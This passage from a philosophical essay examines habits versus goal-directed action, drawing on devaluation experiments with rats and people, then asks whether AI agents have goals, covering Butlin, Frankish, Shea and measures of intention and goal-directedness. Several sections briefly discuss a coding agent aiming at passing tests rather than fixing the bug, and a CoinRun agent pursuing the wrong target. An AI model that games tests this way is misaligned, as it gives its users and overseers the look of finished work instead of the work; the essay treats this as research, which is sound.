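In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to find the same effect of training in people. Participants trained for either one day or three, pressing keys for two snacks, and then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Those with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those with three days didn't.

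De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits by longer training, and the last two attempts closely followed Tricomi's procedure.

| People | Task | Less training | More training | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Pressing a pedal to avoid a shock to one wrist | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | Disconnecting the electrodes on one wrist |
| 72 | Pressing a pedal to avoid a loud noise in one ear | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | Removing one earpiece |
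| 43 | Pressing keys to win coins | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | Announcing that some coins now cost points |
| 64 | Pressing keys for M&Ms or Fritos | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses | Eating one snack until full |
| 51 | Pressing keys for M&Ms or popcorn | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses | Eating one snack until full |

People adjusted to the change in all five experiments. In the shock experiment, they cut their responses by 74% on average for the disconnected wrist and by 2% for the other wrist. But longer training didn't make them adjust less in any of the experiments. There was a hint of an effect only in the noise experiment, in the group with 48 trials, not the one with 96.

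Later attempts have mostly had similar results. Molinero and colleagues ran three experiments with 50, 57 and 147 people. In the first, people trained on one cue for 24 two-minute blocks and on another for 6. When pressing became counterproductive, they went from pressing in about 90% of the available seconds to under 40%, whichever cue they saw. Those who kept pressing tended to believe that it still helped.

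Two other research teams repeated Tricomi's study and again found no effect of training. Most people in both training groups hadn't adjusted to the devaluation at all, so the teams concluded that one day of the task was enough to produce habits. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the snacks with gold and diamonds that stood for real money, then announced that one of the two would now reduce people's earnings. Most of the 107 participants stopped pressing for it, however long they had trained, and those who carried on had often misunderstood the announcement. The researchers also reanalysed the data from the two snack studies and found that people whose snack had lost less of its appeal were more likely to go on pressing.

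This explanation seems better than the idea that habits form in a day, and it matches what happened with the overtrained rats. In both cases, an action that looked like a habit may have been a sensible way to get something the agent still wanted.

That doesn't mean people have no habits. De Wit and colleagues mention a study in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there but not in a meeting room. People in a laboratory may be paying too much attention for their habits to show. Researchers have had more success revealing habits when they gave people less time to respond. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), people switched between two sets of learned responses, and those with more training were more likely to fall back on the practised set when they answered within about a second. The difference largely vanished when they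 took two and a half to three seconds. *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* (2026) likewise found that longer training made people slower to change a response under time pressure.

However, this kind of test differs from devaluation because it shows that an old response gets in the way of a new one, not that the person has stopped caring about the outcome. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) compared the two approaches under time pressure and got different results from them. In one apparent success with devaluation itself, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) used a phone game and found that longer training made people less sensitive to the change in value.

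The same study casts doubt on the idea that habits are just model-free learning. People who relied more on model-free learning in a separate task were more likely to stay goal-directed, while reliance on model-based learning was unrelated to whether they did. Two earlier studies that de Wit and colleagues cite found that sensitivity to devaluation was linked to model-based learning but not to model-free learning. So the numerical example shows why a model-free learner would fail the devaluation test, but it doesn't show that people who fail the test are model-free learners.

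### Does a rat that passes have beliefs?

A rat that presses a lever less for devalued pellets must have some state that connects pressing with pellets in particular. The rat could also press less because being sick left it with less energy, but experimenters can rule this out by training two actions with different outcomes and devaluing only one, as de Wit and colleagues did with people.

We could call this state a belief that pressing produces pellets, or a learned map of which actions lead to which outcomes. It has much of what Davidson's theory needs from a belief about means. It can be wrong, because the experimenter can disconnect the lever. The rat revises it when pressing stops working, which O'Brien's imaginary bee could not do. Together with what the rat wants, it produces an action that makes sense.

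On the other hand, the rat, like D.F., often can't use its information for more than one purpose. The rats that felt sick after eating sugar avoided the place where it arrived but kept pressing the lever for it. A person who learned that the woman's tea was poisoned would stop reaching for the cup and also warn the guest. In this respect the rats fit Hurley's account of reasons that hold only in one context better than they fit Davidson's account of belief.

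The devaluation test doesn't refute Davidson, who could call the rat's state a map and keep the word "belief" for creatures with language. But he would then need to explain why an action that depends on what the agent expects and wants isn't intentional, and the agent's inability to talk doesn't seem to be enough. A two-level theorist who drops the language requirement can count the rat's pressing as intentional without changing the rest of the theory.

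### Is a habit aimed at anything?

Psychologists call an action "goal-directed" only if it meets both of Heyes and Dickinson's criteria. Frankfurt applied the term to anything the agent guides, including a spider's walk. So an action that psychologists call a habit can still be goal-directed in Frankfurt's sense.

Suppose the woman always reaches for her cup when she sits down, and today she does it even though she knows the tea has gone cold and she dislikes cold tea. Her reach fails the devaluation test, but her hand would still follow the cup if someone moved it. In Anscombe's terms, she may be reaching for the cup intentionally without intentionally getting herself a drink. The experimenters changed the value of the pellets but didn't make lever pressing itself less attractive, so their results bear on whether the rat was intentionally "getting pellets", not on whether it was intentionally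 "pressing the lever".

A habit might involve a representation of the outcome. Castelfranchi's *Purposiveness of Human Behavior* (2022) distinguishes goals from mere expectations. Someone who brakes out of habit expects the car to slow down and would be surprised if it didn't. But on his account the situation triggers the braking, and the expectation only helps to strengthen or weaken the habit afterwards. An agent with a goal first compares how things are with how they should be, then looks for something to do about the difference. If Castelfranchi is right, a failed devaluation test shows only that a representation of the outcome didn't produce the action, and the agent may still have had one.

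This leaves room for a one-level theorist to say that habits are directed at their objects, much as Dreyfus says of skilled movements. To support this, an experiment would have to change something about the lever. If an overtrained rat found the lever after someone moved it, and pressed it with its other paw when its usual paw was stuck, a fixed link between a sight and a movement would not explain its behavior, even if it didn't want the pellets.

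## What would make it true that an AI agent has a goal?

Suppose someone asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to fix a bug. The agent reads the code, changes a line, runs a test, gets an error message, changes something else and stops when the test passes. We would naturally say that its goal was to fix the bug, just as we say that a rat pressing a lever is after food. Philosophers disagree about what would make this true. Some think it depends on how the system learned, or on whether it keeps itself going as a living thing does. Neither condition involves belief, so a one-level theorist could accept either. Others think the agent must have beliefs and desires, which they look for in the pattern of its behaviour or in its inner states. A few think that no language model has goals of the relevant kind.

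### Learning from consequences

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that an action is behaviour governed by thought. Suppose a bird tries pellets of several colours and learns to eat the red ones. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. Because this state goes with red pellets, which taste good, it comes to trigger pecking. Dretske thought the bird then believes, in a simple sense, that there is a red pellet in front of it. A thermostat also has a state that goes with low temperatures and turns on the heating, but its makers built in that link, so Dretske didn't count it as an agent. Daniel Dennett asked why learning should count when evolution and design don't. Butlin grants Dretske the learning requirement, though he admits it needs a fuller defence.

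Butlin's own complaint is that the theory counts too many things as agents. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, it assigned a probability to each category for a given picture, and an algorithm then adjusted the network to make the correct label more likely. As a result, some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation the pattern causes the output "panda". AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it only performs a function, as a heart does, and doesn't seem to be pursuing a goal.

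Butlin compares it with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games as well as people. DQN receives the pixels on the screen, chooses a joystick move and then receives any change in the score. Nobody tells it which move was correct, and each move affects what appears on the screen next. A move that earns no points may still be necessary to earn points later.

DQN can learn to make such moves because its algorithm passes credit backwards. It estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, which is the total reward it can expect to follow. After each action it corrects this estimate in the direction of an error:

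R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action in that state, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose that in the first room of a game the system can take a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or open a door, which earns nothing but leads to treasure worth 10. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each correction moves an estimate a fifth of the way to its target. The first time the system opens the door and takes the treasure, its estimate for taking the treasure rises to 2, while its estimate for opening the door stays at 0. The next time it opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8, so the estimate for opening the door rises to 0.36. With enough repetition, the estimate for the treasure approaches 10 and the estimate for the door approaches 9, well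 above the coin's 1. The system then opens the door because of what this leads to. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour.

AlexNet can't learn anything like this. Its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training algorithm would ignore such an effect even if there were one.

On Butlin's "instrumental view", an agent is something that has learned to respond selectively to its inputs. The learning process must use information about how the system's outputs affect its later inputs, and must promote a certain kind of feedback over a whole episode. Butlin holds that all and only such systems have goals. This excludes some systems that reinforcement-learning researchers study, such as a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best. Such a program isn't generally an agent, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next.

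On this view, a system must have the right kind of history to be an agent. We could use supervised learning, the method used to train AlexNet, to train a second system to copy every move DQN makes. It would play just as well, but Butlin denies that it would be an agent, because its training took no account of where the moves lead. He similarly accepts that "swampman", a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. This is a considerable weakness of the view, because no one could tell from watching DQN and its copy play which of them was trying to win.

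For Butlin, whether a language model is an agent depends on how it was trained. In basic training, a model predicts the next word of an existing text, and its predictions don't change the text. He concludes that a model with only this training is not an agent, even though each word it produces in later use becomes part of its next input. But developers often train language models further by reinforcement learning. A coding agent rewarded whenever its work on a whole task made the tests pass would seem to meet his conditions.

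It is less clear which goal the agent would have. If fixing the bug and passing the test nearly always went together in training, the training favoured both equally. Hutto made the same point about frogs, whose ancestors did equally well by snapping at flies and at small dark things. The agent's history shows that its behaviour has a target, but may not show whether to describe that target as fixing the bug or as passing the test.

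Butlin's basic notion of agency fits a one-level account, since a system can have a goal in his sense without any belief about what its actions lead to. DQN is a model-free learner and would fail a devaluation test. Butlin says he isn't describing goal-directed behaviour in the psychologists' sense, which contrasts with habit, so his use of "goal" is looser than theirs.

A more demanding kind of agency involves something like belief. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead are capable of what may reasonably be called action for reasons. One such algorithm, R-Max, calculates the expected total reward of every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, then takes the first action in the best sequence.

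Like the model-based rat, a system that searches ahead stores the information that the door leads to the treasure separately from the information that the treasure is worth having. These correspond fairly well to the belief about means and the pro attitude in Davidson's account. DQN's training merges the two into a single number for each move. We can explain why that number is high by mentioning the treasure, but DQN doesn't use any representation of the treasure when it opens the door. This seems a good reason to say that only the system that searches ahead acts for a reason of its own.

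### Patterns of behaviour

Interpretationists think a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them best makes sense of its behaviour. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, calls such theories "shallow", as opposed to "deep" theories on which beliefs and desires are inner states that cause behaviour. His discussion follows Dennett, who distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. We can apply the laws of physics, assume that the system will work as designed, or take the "intentional stance", which means ascribing to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have and predicting that it will act rationally on them. If an animal is short of water and can see a pool, we predict that it will go to the pool unless it also sees a predator there.

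For Dennett, anything really does have beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing them to it, and couldn't feasibly predict it as well by other means. To play against a chess computer, we have to consider whether it wants our bishop. Even a thermostat could count as a very simple case, but we shouldn't ascribe beliefs about rooms or boilers to it, since it can't distinguish them from other things. Dennett would say only that it believes that something is too something. Butlin would not count the thermostat as an agent, because it hasn't learned anything.

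It doesn't follow that we can ascribe desires to anything we like. We could say that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground, but this gives us no way to predict when it will fall. If we say that someone wants coffee, we can predict that they will walk to a café, stop after a few cups and perhaps go back the next day.

Interpretationism has the form of a two-level account, because it explains an action by a belief and a desire. But it treats the belief and desire as a pattern in what the system does, so they need not be separate states between its inputs and outputs. Davidson was an interpretationist too, though he also required that a reason cause the action. His claim that belief requires language counts against dogs having beliefs, but it can't be used as simply against language models.

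Frankish tried the intentional stance on ChatGPT 3.5. He asked where the novelist Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome that day, where the bride was, and which town a woman called Sally should visit to see where her favourite author, Balzac, was married. Its answers were all consistent. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted them without ascribing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. It did less well in another trial, where it answered Paris.

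Frankish is much less willing to ascribe desires to a chatbot. He thinks that people want to inform and advise one another because they need cooperation, whereas a chatbot has no needs that informing anyone would meet. But since beliefs alone don't lead to action, he suggests that a chatbot has only one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game, which means responding to text in ways that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. On this account, ChatGPT said that Balzac was married in Berdychiv because that was a good move in the game. He calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but only one goal.

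Frankish argues that if we said instead that the chatbot wants to predict the next word, we would have to ascribe to it very detailed beliefs about sequences of words, and we would be no better at predicting its answers than if we thought about how it was designed.

Frankish's argument against richer desires seems weaker when applied to a coding agent. He says we credit people with many desires because their speech is bound up with a great deal of other behaviour. The coding agent's text is also bound up with other behaviour, since it edits files and runs tests. If someone moved the faulty function to another file, we would expect the agent to look for it there, because we suppose it is trying to fix the bug. A lack of needs doesn't settle the matter either, since Frankish allows that a chess computer wants to play chess even though it has no needs.

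In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein think that coding agents provide striking evidence for interpretationists. These agents divide an objective into smaller ones, write a plan, follow it and try something else when it fails. We can naturally describe them as having beliefs about the code, a desire to satisfy the user and an intention to carry out the plan. But they also see reasons for doubt. The user sets the objective, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and the agent's tendencies come from several sources that may conflict, including its original training and its instructions. The point about memory applies only to agents that keep no record between sessions, and it doesn't seem decisive even for them, since a person with severe amnesia can still be trying to make a cup of tea.

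They think instability may be the most serious problem. A small change in the wording of a request can make a language model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see its behaviour as serving a single goal. One reply is that the changes serve a stable goal, such as pleasing the user. A model that says different things to different users may then be insincere, but that wouldn't show that it has no beliefs.

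Another reply is that each conversation is roughly its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires, so we would be wrong to look for one set of desires belonging to the whole model. Simon Goldstein explains this view in a comment on the pauldfr Substack. He shares it with Harvey Lederman, with whom he wrote in 2025 about what ChatGPT wants. On their view, if you ask for a poem today and a game of chess tomorrow, you deal with two agents, and only the second wants to beat you at chess.

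This answer seems sensible, but it could make goals too easy to ascribe. If we counted a new agent every time the behaviour changed, no inconsistency would ever count against ascribing goals, and the ascriptions would predict very little. Goldstein and Lederman avoid this difficulty because we can identify where a conversation begins and ends without checking whether the behaviour is consistent. But an agent that dropped its apparent goal halfway through a conversation because the user rephrased a sentence would still be a problem for them.

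Lederman had already argued, in a 2024 paper with Kyle Mahowald, that some kinds of model output can be meaningful only if the model is a genuine speaker. For example, if a model makes up a name for someone and goes on using it, the name can't get its meaning from earlier uses, because there are none. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for a particular person or thing. So we must say that the model has an intention, find another theory of naming, or deny that the new name means anything. This is some evidence that models have intentions, though someone who already doubts that models mean anything can take the last option without giving up much.

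### States that represent a goal

In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Nicholas Shea calls a system outcome-directed if its behaviour reliably brings about an outcome, and goal-directed if inner states that represent the outcome produce the behaviour. For interpretationists, being outcome-directed is enough to have a goal, but representationalists require a system to be goal-directed. This brings representationalists closer to the two-level accounts that count belief and intention among the causes of an action. We would have to examine a coding agent's inner states to find out whether it has a goal in the representationalists' sense.

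We can do this more easily with a neural network than with a brain. In one experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The model learned to produce legal moves. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to predict from the model's inner activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The model wasn't simply repeating games it had memorised. Every game begins with one of four moves, and when the researchers left all the games that began with one of them out of the training, the model played those games equally well.

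A probe can find information in a system that the system doesn't use. But Goldstein and Levinstein also review evidence that language models' outputs depend on their inner states, as we would expect if those states are representations. They conclude that there is strong evidence that language models represent the world.

It doesn't follow that the models represent goals. The Othello model represents where the pieces are, which is the belief side of Davidson's pair, but this doesn't show whether anything in the model represents winning, or even playing legally, as something to bring about. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that rich representations may not play the right role in producing behaviour to count as beliefs or desires. They think representationalists are better placed than interpretationists to settle the question eventually, because we have complete access to the inside of a language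 model. They seem right about the access, but we could list all of a network's activations without knowing which of them matter.

Under Ward's condition, a state that represents the repaired bug should be able to lead to the repair through different behaviours, such as editing a line or replacing a whole file, and small changes in the state should lead to small changes in what the agent tries to achieve. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, Iwan Williams discusses whether language models have representations that resemble intentions rather than beliefs. Most of the evidence that Goldstein and Levinstein review is about representations of how things are.

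Shea thinks an agent must also weigh its goals against one another in a fairly stable way. A person at a buffet wants food but also wants friends' respect, so they don't gorge themselves. Now suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a program faster and keep it easy to read. The agent makes the code faster but obscure, then rewrites it for clarity and makes it slow, then speeds it up again. Each change could come from an inner state that accurately represents one of the two goals, but the agent as a whole would be undoing its own work. Without some stable trade-off, a system is poor at achieving any of its goals, however well it calculates the next step.

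Interpretationists build this requirement in from the start, because there is no point in ascribing goals to behaviour that constantly undermines itself. Representationalists have to add it, because if beliefs and desires are separate inner states, nothing guarantees that they will fit together. Shea also thinks that more sophisticated systems need it more, since a system with more ways to choose and control its behaviour has more ways to act against itself. Butlin's conditions don't include the requirement, though a system that learns to increase a single reward must in effect trade off whatever contributes to it.

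Shea sensibly treats coherence as a matter of degree, since people are often incoherent too. Someone who starts a diet on Monday and buys a cake on Tuesday has two conflicting goals rather than none. Shea's condition is therefore a reason to call some systems more fully agents than others, but it doesn't determine exactly when a system has no goals.

### Staying alive

None of these accounts requires that a goal matter to the system that has it. The philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and two colleagues proposed in 2009 that an agent must meet three conditions, which a bacterium swimming towards sugar illustrates. The bacterium is an individual because its own activity builds and repairs the boundary between it and its surroundings. It is the source of its movement, so its relation to those surroundings is asymmetrical. Its behaviour has a norm because the bacterium falls apart without food, which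 makes some ways of swimming better for it than others. None of the conditions involves belief, so this is a one-level account, but it requires something that no ordinary machine has.

In a 2024 paper, Barandiaran and Lola Almendros argued that language models don't meet the conditions for agency, because a model is not the product of its own activity and does not generate its own goals. They thought it also partly fails the asymmetry condition, because it is not the lasting source of its interactions. A coding agent that works for hours after one request does better on asymmetry, but it fails the other two conditions just as clearly.

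In a symposium talk reported by Facal (2026) in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Clémence Bergerot proposed similar criteria for reinforcement-learning systems. She thinks these systems have a rudimentary identity, some influence on their environment and something like a norm, because they adjust their behaviour to gain reward. But designers fix the reward and the boundary between system and environment. She concludes that we should talk about degrees of agency, whereas Barandiaran treats his conditions as necessary.

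According to *Desire homuncularism*, Dennett also suggested late in his career, in 2017, that genuine minds need parts that have their own simpler forms of caring and agency. That would be a large change from the view that a chess computer really wants to win, because nothing inside the computer cares about anything.

A goal can plausibly matter to an organism in a way that it can't matter to present machines, but a goal need not serve the life of whoever has it. A prisoner on hunger strike clearly has a goal, and pursuing it harms the body that norms like the bacterium's would protect. A defender of self-maintenance could say that the prisoner is maintaining something else, such as an identity or a political commitment. But metabolism need not play any special part in maintaining these, so it is harder to explain why a machine couldn't do the same.

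The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who compared natural and artificial agents in 2025, has a less restrictive account of natural agents. He describes them as feedback-control systems, which compare the situation they perceive with a goal and act to reduce the difference. A coding agent that compares a test result with the required result fits this part of the description. On Tomasello's account, evolution supplies an animal's basic goals and the individual decides how to pursue them, so even natural agents don't choose all their goals.

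### Borrowed goals

A common objection is that the goals of AI agents belong to the people who build and use them. In another talk that Facal reports, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre says that agency in the philosophical sense involves pursuing one's own ends, while AI systems have goals that others assign. Interpretationists face a similar objection, since the desire they ascribe to a coding agent may just repeat the user's instruction.

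But where a goal came from doesn't determine who has it now. A plumber repairs a leak because a customer asked him to, and repairing the leak is still his goal while he works. If a guest asks for tea and the woman goes to get it, she has taken on the guest's goal. Jeff Sebo, who spoke at the same symposium, warns against holding AI systems to a stricter standard than people, whose biology and upbringing shape what they want.

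However, the plumber took the job for his own reasons, such as needing the money, and he could have refused it. A coding agent may have no further aim in doing what the user says. This makes the agent much less independent than the plumber, but I don't think it makes the goal unreal. A soldier who obeys an order without thinking about why still aims at what the order specifies.

The objection is stronger against systems that only imitate. The copy of DQN makes moves that lead to treasure, but only because DQN learned to make them. A language model that wrote the steps of a repair only because people's texts usually contain such steps would be in the same position. An agent that adjusts its next edit to the result of its last one does more than imitate.

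### Is it only reproducing patterns?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that language models lack the beliefs and intentions they would need to mean anything. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, she may be talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and her intention determines which. A model that produced this sentence would need an intention too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow the intention to be implicit, which requires only a connection between an inner representation and behaviour. It is enough that Sita's thought about the animal explains why she spoke.

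They give several reasons for thinking that language models lack even this. A model receives text as numerical codes for short strings of characters, and the code for "bat" is the same in both senses. It is trained to predict which code comes next, so any implicit intention it has is an intention to predict codes. It also chooses its words partly at random, so it can give inconsistent answers to the same question. When Sita tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers facts about the subway and wants to help. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a model has no memories of Jackson Heights to consult, only information about which codes tend to occur together.

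The point about codes seems mistaken. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, a model starts with the same list of numbers for a word wherever it occurs, but each layer of the network then updates the list based on the surrounding words. The state for "bat" can therefore differ between a sentence about cricket and one about caves. The argument from training is also doubtful, because representing the world may be a good way to predict text about it. The Othello model was trained only to predict moves, but it came to represent the board.

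Randomness does not rule out a goal either. If a coding agent fixes the same bug with different edits on different occasions, it is doing what we would expect of a system that aims at the fix and can reach it in several ways. Inconsistent results would count more strongly against a goal, but then the problem is instability again. In any case, Hattiangadi and Schoubye are mainly concerned with what a speaker needs to refer and communicate. A dog can try to get a bone without meaning anything by its barks, so a model's outputs could be meaningless even if the agent had a goal.

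Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reply from the opposite direction in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They think we should start from plain observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, rather than from a theory of mind or the details of how the system works. They argue that someone who answers a question normally knows the answer, that whoever knows something believes it, and that whoever acts has intentions. They conclude that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. But opponents can reject the observations they start from. Frankish would do so, because he thinks a chatbot makes moves in a game and doesn't literally advise or inform anyone.

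Frankish's own reply to the sceptics is more modest and probably safer. He attributes beliefs to a chatbot because doing so helps us predict what it will say, and he attributes only as much desire as we need for the prediction. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly treats beliefs and desires as less demanding states than consciousness, and recommends more caution about attributing consciousness.

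### Having a goal and wanting something

Philosophers often treat having a goal as a kind of desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) lists having world conquest as one's goal among the states that philosophers have grouped together, along with wanting a drink and preferring mangoes to peaches.

In "Desire in AI", a forthcoming chapter listed on PhilPeople, Butlin says that many AI systems arguably pursue goals, such as winning games or helping users, and treats whether any of them have desires as a further question.

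His earlier paper "Why Hunger is not a Desire" (2017) suggests what the difference might be. He distinguishes desires from basic drives, such as the drive for food, based partly on animal experiments. The rats that adjusted their pressing for sugar water only after drinking it while thirsty fit this distinction. Their drive had changed, but they still had to learn what sugar water was worth to them when thirsty. On this view, a desire depends on having learned the value of a particular outcome, and a drive is one of the things that affect that value.

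DQN has a goal in Butlin's sense, but it assigns values only to moves, so it is hard to find a desire for treasure in it. R-Max comes closer to having such a desire, because it stores an expected reward for each state. A coding agent's instruction specifies an outcome, but we don't know whether anything in the agent values that outcome or whether the instruction only steers its behavior. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini have argued that some language agents have beliefs and desires. According to teaching slides from Sorbonne Université, Butlin agrees with them that many language agents are genuine agents but disagrees with them about desire.

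Other philosophers connect desire with feeling. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, holds that desires that involve pleasure and displeasure are quite distinct from goal states, and that many philosophers have confused the two. Someone can have the goal of finishing a tax return without feeling drawn to it at all. If Carruthers is right, an agent that felt nothing could still have goals but would lack desires of that kind.

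A two-level theorist need not insist on the richer state. Davidson's term "pro attitude" covers moral principles and social conventions, which a person can act on without any craving. So if a coding agent had a state that directed it toward repairing the bug, and a belief that a certain edit would repair it, it would have roughly the pair of states that Davidson required, whether or not it wanted anything in the ordinary sense.

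## Can an AI agent's goals be measured?

To tell whether an AI agent acts intentionally, a two-level theorist needs a way to find out what it believes and what it is aiming at. Much of the current research starts from two 2024 papers. One defines what it is for an agent to intend an outcome, and the other measures how well a goal predicts an agent's behaviour. Researchers have since tested language models in similar ways and begun to look for goals in their internal states.

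### Intending an outcome

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention roughly as follows. An agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would become at least as good for the agent as the one it chose, once that other action was guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

In their example, Alice waters her plants, which makes them grow. Suppose she values growing plants at 10 and the effort of watering at −2. She also wets the garden path, which she doesn't care about.

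| | Watering | Not watering |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0 |
| If the plants would grow either way | 8 | 10 |
| If the path would get wet either way | 8 | 0 |

Alice would do better not to water her plants if they would grow anyway, so she waters them to make them grow. She would have no reason to stop if the path were going to get wet anyway, so she doesn't intend to wet it. The test also works for the woman who reaches for a cup to calm her guest. She wouldn't reach if the cup were already in her hand, but she would still reach if her sleeve were going to get buttery anyway.

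People sometimes act for several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Suppose giving money to charity costs Alice 6 and brings her three benefits worth 4 each: she helps people, looks good to her friends and pays less tax. Giving is worth 12 − 6 = 6 to her. If she could get one of the benefits without giving, keeping the money would be worth only 4, so the simple test would imply that she intends none of them. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of outcomes that would make keeping the money at least as good as giving if she got them either way. Any two benefits form such a set, since 4 + 4 = 8, so each benefit is in at least one set and she intends all three. She doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which also comes with giving, because it isn't in any of these sets.

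An agent's intentions depend on its beliefs, which Ward and colleagues represent as a causal model, a diagram of how the agent thinks its decisions affect other things. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be his uncle. By Ward and colleagues' definition, Louis didn't intend to run over his uncle, because he didn't believe that the pedestrian was his uncle.

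That seems right, but ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Davidson's nervous climber knows whom he is holding, and he doesn't let go intentionally either. The definition doesn't explain why, because it only identifies the reasons for a decision, and the climber never decided anything. Ward and colleagues say they are defining the intention with which an agent acts, which they distinguish from intentional action. So they assume that we already know which parts of a system's behaviour are its decisions.

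### Testing for intention in behaviour

It is hard to find out what causal model an AI system has, so Ward and colleagues also offer a purely behavioural definition, which tests whether the system changes what it does when an outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two definitions agree if the system would choose the best policy under any change to its environment, and if it changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. The first condition is a strong assumption. A system that met it would need a roughly correct picture of its environment, so the theorem mostly doesn't cover systems with false beliefs.

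The behavioural test is still useful. In the video game CoinRun, an AI agent runs through a level to collect a coin, which is normally at the far right. Lauro Langosco and colleagues put the coin directly in front of an agent trained this way, and it carried on to the end of the level. So it hadn't intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many different places, did change course. We couldn't have told the two agents apart in a normal level.

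A similar experiment could help show what the coding agent is aiming at, since its training may have favoured fixing the bug and passing the test equally. We could make the test pass without fixing the bug. If the agent then stopped work, that would suggest it was aiming to pass the test.

Ward and colleagues tried the method on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek medical help.

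The method works less well in another case. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user repeated the request and added the explosive's name and that they already knew how to make it. According to the behavioural test, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, it may have known all along, and the added information made it give more weight to avoiding harm. We can't tell from its answers whether its beliefs or its goals changed.

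### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's idea that we can ascribe a goal to a system if this helps us predict what it does. They compare a prediction that assumes the system is pursuing a certain goal with a prediction that it acts at random. The difference in accuracy is its "maximum entropy goal-directedness", or MEG. If the system can see its situation at each step, the formula is

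MEG = max over β of E [ Σ ( log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

- **s** is a situation, **d** is the action the system takes in it, and **n** is the number of actions it could have taken.
- **π_β(d | s)** is the probability of that action if the system were pursuing the goal. We represent the goal by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.
- **β** represents how reliably the system pursues the goal. At 0 it acts at random, and at high values it nearly always takes the best action. At negative values it tends to avoid the goal.
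- **Σ** adds up all the system's decisions, and **E** takes the average over what the system really does.
- **max** means that we use whichever β gives the best predictions.

The name comes from the choice of π_β, which is the most random of the policies that would achieve the goal to a given degree. This choice avoids assuming anything else about the system.

In their example, a mouse has some cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability. It moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1, so a mouse pursuing cheese would move towards it with probability

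e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

This equals 0.8 when β is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. The average log-probability of the mouse's real moves is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. If we assume instead that it moves at random, we get log(1/2) = −0.69. So the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | Average log-probability with the best β | MEG |
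|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 90% | −0.33 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score as one that always finds it, because a utility function for cheese predicts both equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that the first mouse could get a negative score instead.

The highest possible score grows with the number of decisions, so a mouse that always chose correctly over ten such choices would score 6.9. This makes sense if we think of MEG as the strength of the evidence for a goal, since a long run of good choices is less likely to be an accident. The score is 0 for any outcome that the system can't affect, and it stays the same if we double the value of every outcome.

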